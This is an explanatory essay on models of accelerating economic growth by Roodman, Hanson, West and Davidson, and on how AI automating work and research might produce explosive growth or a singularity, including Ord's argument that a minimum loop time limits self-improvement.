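Roodman, Hanson and West all describe growth that has sped up over history, but they disagree about when the speeding up happens.

| | Roodman | Hanson | West |
|---|---|---|---|
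| What grows | GWP | World output | City population |
| Growth rate within an era | No separate eras; the rate always rises with size | Constant | Rises with size |
| Change between eras | None | The rate increases more than a hundredfold | Growth slows, then an innovation starts a new cycle |
| Infinite size at a finite date | Yes | Only if ever faster modes follow without end | Yes, in every cycle that runs its full course |

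Hanson's transitions and West's resets are easy to confuse because both involve major innovations. In Hanson's model, an innovation moves the economy to a permanently higher growth rate, and no crisis has to come first. In West's, an innovation gets a city out of a crisis caused by its own accelerating growth. The Industrial Revolution could be an example of either, but West's model would require a shortage beforehand.

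### Can the ancient data decide?

Researchers still disagree about whether growth accelerated continuously or in separate modes, according to *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post that defends the possibility of explosive growth this century. The post points to a long debate that followed an essay by Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel argues that the estimates for early history are too poor to distinguish a hyperbola from a few jumps, and that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ enough to have had separate growth patterns.

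In Roodman's own figures, GWP grew by 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and AD 1 and by 0.10% a year between AD 1 and 1700. GWP was 39 times larger in AD 1 than in 5000 BC, so with a B of 0.55 the growth rate should have been about 7.5 times higher in the later period. A constant rate for the whole farming era fits these averages better.

If the series starts in 10,000 BC instead, growth averages only 0.04% a year up to AD 1 and more than doubles afterwards. Much of the evidence for acceleration before industrialization therefore comes from the years between 10,000 and 5000 BC, for which the data consist of two population estimates, 4 million and 5 million. Roodman adopts error margins of ±100% for 10,000 BC and ±75% for AD 1. His early GWP figures are also little more than population figures, because he set income at subsistence in 10,000 BC and interpolated most later values up to 1500.

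Roodman replies, in part, that any curve can fit the data if its errors can take any form, so comparing curves requires an explicit account of how the errors arise. Hanson reports that his growth modes miss the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola, but his model has more adjustable parameters and doesn't include such an account. Roodman tested his own model against constant exponential growth and firmly rejected constant growth. That test rules out a single growth rate for all 12,000 years, but not the alternative Garfinkel and Hanson have in mind, which is one rate for farming and a higher one for industry.

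Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, since his test showed that the industrial revolution was too large to be noise around his curve. He argues that growth could still explode. If each mode is much faster than the last and ends after a similar number of doublings, the modes shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Hanson himself thinks it unreasonable to expect an endless series, because growth would reach physical limits. Cold Takes concludes that separate modes would weaken the case for explosive growth without overturning it, but concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern.

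The choice of shape matters more for forecasting than this agreement suggests. On Roodman's curve, a growing economy must accelerate, and its size determines when. In Hanson's model, the industrial economy eventually settles at a steady growth rate until something new appears. Past jumps show that another is possible but provide very little evidence of when it would happen. A date such as 2047 therefore depends on the continuous curve, which is the part of the evidence that Garfinkel disputes.

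### Three exponents, three waiting times

Even if growth follows a hyperbola, the waiting time depends heavily on B. The table below applies three estimates of B to an economy growing at 3% a year. It also shows when growth would reach 30%, the rate in Davidson's forecast, and how much larger the economy would be by then.

| Exponent | Years to the singularity | Years to 30% growth | Increase in size by then |
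|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (West, cities) | 222 | 200 | 4.6 million times |
| 0.55 (Roodman, GWP) | 61 | 55 | 66 times |
| 1.22 (Kremer, world population) | 27 | 25 | 6.6 times |

These figures show how sensitive the equation is to its exponent. They are not forecasts, because the exponents describe different things. West's exponent applies to city populations, and a city can grow by attracting people from elsewhere, which the world cannot do. With an exponent as low as his, an economy would have to become millions of times larger before growth reached 30%, and it would probably hit physical limits long before then.

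The gap between Kremer's and Roodman's estimates, by contrast, comes mainly from the statistical method and the years covered. Using population instead of GWP explains little of it, because Roodman got a B of 0.56 when he applied his method to world population, almost the same as for GWP. Kremer's 1.22 comes from data up to 1960, whereas Roodman's data include the later half century of slowing population growth. Roodman's median explosion date for population is 2175.

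## What AI changes in Davidson's model and in West's

Roodman's date of 2047 depends on growth still rising with output, but growth in the richest countries has been steady for more than a century. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) explains why the acceleration stopped and how AI could restart it. Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30% a year and asks whether it could happen by 2100. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3%.

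Open Philanthropy asked because economic evidence that growth would stay near 3% would mean Ajeya Cotra's AI forecasts were too high. Cotra, Davidson's colleague, had estimated about a 50% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100 of AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year.

### Why growth sped up and then steadied

Davidson's explanation depends on accumulable inputs, which people can increase by investing output. For most of the last 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable, and reinvesting output in all three made growth accelerate, as in Roodman's model. After about 1880, because of the fall in fertility that Kremer describes, extra output no longer produced extra workers. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating.

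It settled at a steady rate, in Davidson's account, because a growing number of researchers offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the usual equation for this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It is the Jones rule from Kremer's analysis, rewritten as a growth rate:

growth rate of technology = c·L^λ / A^θ

L is research labour, A is again the level of technology, c is a constant, and λ and θ correspond to Kremer's ψ and 1 − φ. Ord assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and that θ is above zero, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 1, θ is 2 and research labour grows by 4% a year. Technology growth then settles at 2% a year, the only rate at which the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast. If research labour grows by only 1% a year, technology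 growth falls to 0.5%. Since population growth is slowing, Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible too.

AI could change this by providing a new kind of labour. If AI systems can replace people in production and research, the economy can invest output in building more AI systems, so all the inputs can be accumulated again. More ideas then lead to more output, which funds more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

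### The case for expecting steady growth

Income per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Davidson weighs this steady trend against the longer record, in which growth has accelerated. In Roodman's data, annual growth in gross world product first exceeded 0.03% in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades. Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gives the long record increasing weight for later dates.

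In the survey Davidson uses, economists expected the steady growth trend to continue to 2100. Every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average less than 5% a year, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. The survey included growth data only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI. An average below 5% could also include a short period of explosive growth. Growth of 2% for 75 years and 30% for the next five averages less than 4%.

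Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". His explanation for the steady growth of the past 150 years matters more than how long it has lasted. If growth became steady because only people could invent new technology, that record is weak evidence about how an economy would grow once AI could invent it too.

### An economy run by machines

Davidson also points out that many models built to explain steady growth predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. The simplest case is an economy in which machines do all the work:

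output = A·K

K is the stock of machines. Suppose the economy invests 25% of output, a year's output equals a third of K, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. Investment adds 8.3% to K, so growth is 3.3%. Doubling technology raises growth to 11.7%, and quadrupling it raises growth to about 28%.

With a fixed human workforce, the same investment would soon stop producing growth. Under the common assumption that doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, output would rise by 29% in total before all investment went to replacing worn-out machines. Full automation removes this limit but does not by itself make growth accelerate. If A stays constant, the machine economy grows at 3.3% forever.

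Growth accelerates only if technology improves as the economy grows. The table shows how strongly the result depends on that link, with the same investment and depreciation as before.

| Rise in technology when capital doubles | Years to 30% growth | Increase in capital by then | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | – | never |
| 10% | 111 | 34,000 times | 133 |
| 20% | 58 | 234 times | 70 |
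| 50% | 26 | 12 times | 31 |

With this link, the machine economy follows the same equation as Roodman's GWP and West's cities. Machines that can do every job might therefore bring explosive growth within a generation, or only after more than a century.

### Work that stays human

AI may never do every job. On a 2026 Stanford Graduate School of Business podcast, the economist Jones said that most jobs have parts that are difficult or impossible to automate, though he made an exception for software engineering. Davidson lists limits to automation among the objections to explosive growth and finds some of these objections partly convincing.

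How much the remaining tasks matter depends on whether more of the other work can make up for them. If it can't, because each product needs a fixed amount of every task, then output can rise at most tenfold when machines take over 90% of the work and everyone moves to the remaining 10%. A tenfold rise could still sustain 30% annual growth for almost nine years, so partial automation could produce a burst of explosive growth without any lasting feedback.

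If machine work can partly make up for scarce human work, growth may accelerate without full automation. This can happen once the returns to capital and the improvement in technology are together large enough. In a standard production formula where doubling capital raises technology by 10%, machines would need to account for about 86% of production. Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether machine work can make up for scarce human work, and the share of tasks that AI can perform does not show whether it can.

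### Energy and adoption

Growth of 30% a year would multiply output by about 190 in two decades, and energy use would grow as much if it rose in proportion. West said in 2024, on the podcast The Great Simplification, that sunlight could in principle supply enough energy for growth to continue almost indefinitely, since people use very little of it. But collecting it requires land, materials and time, and a shortage of any one could slow the whole economy, as resource depletion did in Roodman's simulation.

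People also have to adopt new technology before it raises output, and adoption seems to be getting faster. The physicist Sean Carroll (2024) describes a lecture in which West showed that people take up successive innovations more and more quickly. The record speed at which people adopted ChatGPT fits this trend. But redesigning a factory or a hospital around AI takes far longer than the minutes needed to sign up for a chatbot. Because the feedback in Davidson's model runs through production, the speed of sign-ups is weak evidence of how fast output will grow.

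### The time needed to go round the loop

Davidson's later work, at the research organisation Forethought, concentrates on AI research. Ord describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI already does research as well as people. A now measures how efficiently AI uses computing power. With a fixed amount of computing power C, research labour is C·A, because AI that is twice as efficient can do twice as much work on the same hardware. The earlier equation becomes

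growth rate of A = c·C^λ·A^(λ−θ)

The scale exponent B is therefore λ − θ. If λ is 0.7 and θ is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%, and the model reaches a singularity. If θ is 0.8 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7%, and progress slows. A modest error in measuring either exponent could reverse the forecast. The model describes gains in efficiency rather than intelligence, and does not by itself show how fast GWP would grow.

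Ord argues that such equations make singularities look too easy to reach because they treat improvement as continuous. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Each cycle takes time, and if this time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period. Capability can then grow extremely fast, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date. Roodman made a similar point in 2020, noting that delays in adopting ideas would keep GWP finite.

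A singularity requires the loop time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Trips that take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't shrink quickly enough, because a thousand take 7.5 years, a million take 14.4, and the total has no upper bound. But if each trip takes half as long as the last, starting at two years, infinitely many fit into four years. Capability would then reach a singularity even if each trip added the same fixed amount instead of doubling it.

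A minimum loop time prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose that capability doubles on each trip around the loop, and that loop times halve from two years but cannot fall below three months. After four years, capability is 32 times its starting level, whereas without the minimum it would be infinite. From then on it grows exponentially, at 16-fold a year.

Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time that each round of improvement takes. Developing the next generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades, and designing better pretraining, the main stage of training a model, takes months. AI can revise the software around a model in seconds, but repeating this without changing the model would soon stop helping. He expects progress to accelerate while AI replaces human researchers, then continue at a faster steady rate, and finally level off.

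Ord's result rules out a singularity under these conditions but not explosive growth, which Davidson defines as at least 30% a year. An economy could grow that fast with a loop time of a year or more.

### How far AI research has closed the loop

AI already does some of the research that improves AI. Ord's examples include finding better ways to train neural networks, designing a more efficient way to multiply matrices, writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. These examples don't show how much of the research still depends on people.

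The loop also depends on whether research produces better models at an increasing rate. One common measure, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the time horizon, which reflects the length of the tasks AI systems can complete in routine professional work on computers. Ord describes its recent growth as exponential, or perhaps faster. Growth faster than exponential would fit a working feedback loop, but more computing power or better human ideas could also cause it.

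Even an infinite time horizon would not be enough for AI to do all of a researcher's work. Ord points out that AI would then be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but the test does not measure creativity or the ability to keep learning. Much recent progress has also come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on tasks without such a check. If research depends on skills that AI still lacks, people could remain the bottleneck even as AI takes over more of the work.

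Even if AI research formed a complete feedback loop, Davidson's argument would still require better AI to raise output across the economy and the extra output to pay for more AI.

### What West has said about AI

West has said much more about the pace of innovation than about AI. In the 2020 Santa Fe Institute podcast, he named driverless cars as a possible next major shift. He doubted that the internet would qualitatively change society's trajectory, because people still need to be in the same place to exchange ideas well. In the lecture that Carroll describes, West used the term "technological singularity", which usually refers to AI that designs ever better AI. However, his argument rested on the faster adoption of innovations of every kind and did not depend on AI.

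On The Great Simplification, West warned again that the accelerating pace of life eventually leads to a "socioeconomic heart attack". He also said that he had only begun to apply his theory of cities to the global economy, but that his equations for the whole planet agreed well with data on the rapid growth of human activity since the 1950s.

*The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies* (Hinssen, 2026), an interview with West by the business writer Peter Hinssen, gives AI a more central place. The passage on small companies run with hundreds of AI agents is Hinssen's own. He also paraphrases West as thinking that people are at or near the limit of their ability to keep up with innovation. When Hinssen quoted a prediction that everyone outside the top 0.1% would become a peasant, West replied that this was exactly his concern, and that society might be moving towards "a kind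 of science-fiction elite that controls everything" or towards complete collapse.

None of these remarks puts AI into West's growth equation. *Save 2050* (2026) suggests that rapid urban growth and AI progress could reach their singularities in the same period, but calls this plausible rather than established. The three readings below are inferences from West's equation that West himself does not make.

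### AI as the next reset

AI could be the next major innovation in the series that includes oil, the car and the computer. If it makes people more productive, it raises Y0, the constant that sets output per person. A higher Y0 brings the singularity nearer, as the restart calculation showed.

The city in that calculation was 167 years from its singularity with maintenance included. If AI doubles output per person, growth in the equation rises from 2% to 9% and the singularity is 59 years away. The next innovation would then have to come sooner, so people would have less time to adapt to AI before they had to adapt to something else.

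A real city would probably not respond like this. Births could not sustain 9% growth, and since fertility fell, people have spent much of their extra income on themselves. AI would then raise living standards without making the population grow faster. If a shortage had already slowed the city, AI might instead end the shortage and let growth resume, which would prevent collapse without postponing the singularity.

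### AI as a faster source of innovations

West considers it absurd that people could invent something as important as the internet every six months. AI systems doing research might manage it, which would remove one obstacle to continued growth in his account. But the singularity date would change only if the innovations affected productivity, costs or the scale exponent.

Faster invention may also gain society little time. Suppose that society needs a major innovation after 20 years, another after 10 more, and another after 5 more, with each interval half the last. The intervals add up to 40 years. If developing and adopting an innovation takes at least a year, society can keep up for 38.75 years. If AI cuts that to a month, society can keep up for 39.8 years, about 13 months longer. If each interval is only 10% shorter than the last, which is closer to the gentle acceleration that West's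 exponents imply, the same speedup adds about nine years out of 200.

Ord's minimum loop time applies here too, and the speed at which people adapt probably determines it. AI might design a new technology in a week, but workers would still have to learn to use it and governments to regulate it. If West is right that people are already near the limit of how fast they can adapt, faster invention makes their situation worse. AI could handle some of the adjustment for them, but they would then understand and control less of what had changed.

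### AI as a change in what grows

In West's equation, N is the number of people, but it could instead be the number of workers of every kind, including AI systems. R would then be the yearly cost of running and replacing an AI worker, and E the cost of adding one. This is Davidson's argument in West's terms, because output once again produces more workers.

AI mainly changes the timescale. The ratio E/R is about 20 years for a person, largely because children take so long to grow up. If it is two years for an AI worker and everything else stays the same, the growth rate rises from 2% to 20%, and the singularity is about 17 years away instead of 167.

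That date depends on output per worker still rising with the number of workers. In West's cities it rises because people meet, trade and learn from each other, and data on cities cannot show whether AI systems would also become more productive as their number grew. If they do not, β is 1, and the AI workforce grows at a constant 20% with no singularity. If many copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, β could even be below 1, and growth would slow as their number increased.

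People's capacity to adapt would then affect growth much less. In West's original account, people who cannot keep up stop producing the innovations that growth requires. An economy of AI workers could continue to grow while most people fell behind. This resembles the future West described to Hinssen, in which an elite is in control and everyone else lacks agency.

A falling human population would also matter less for production, because AI workers could replace the missing employees. But West told Hinssen that nobody has a model for an economy whose market is shrinking. AI workers would not make up for the missing customers unless the economy directed more of its output to investment, including building more AI.
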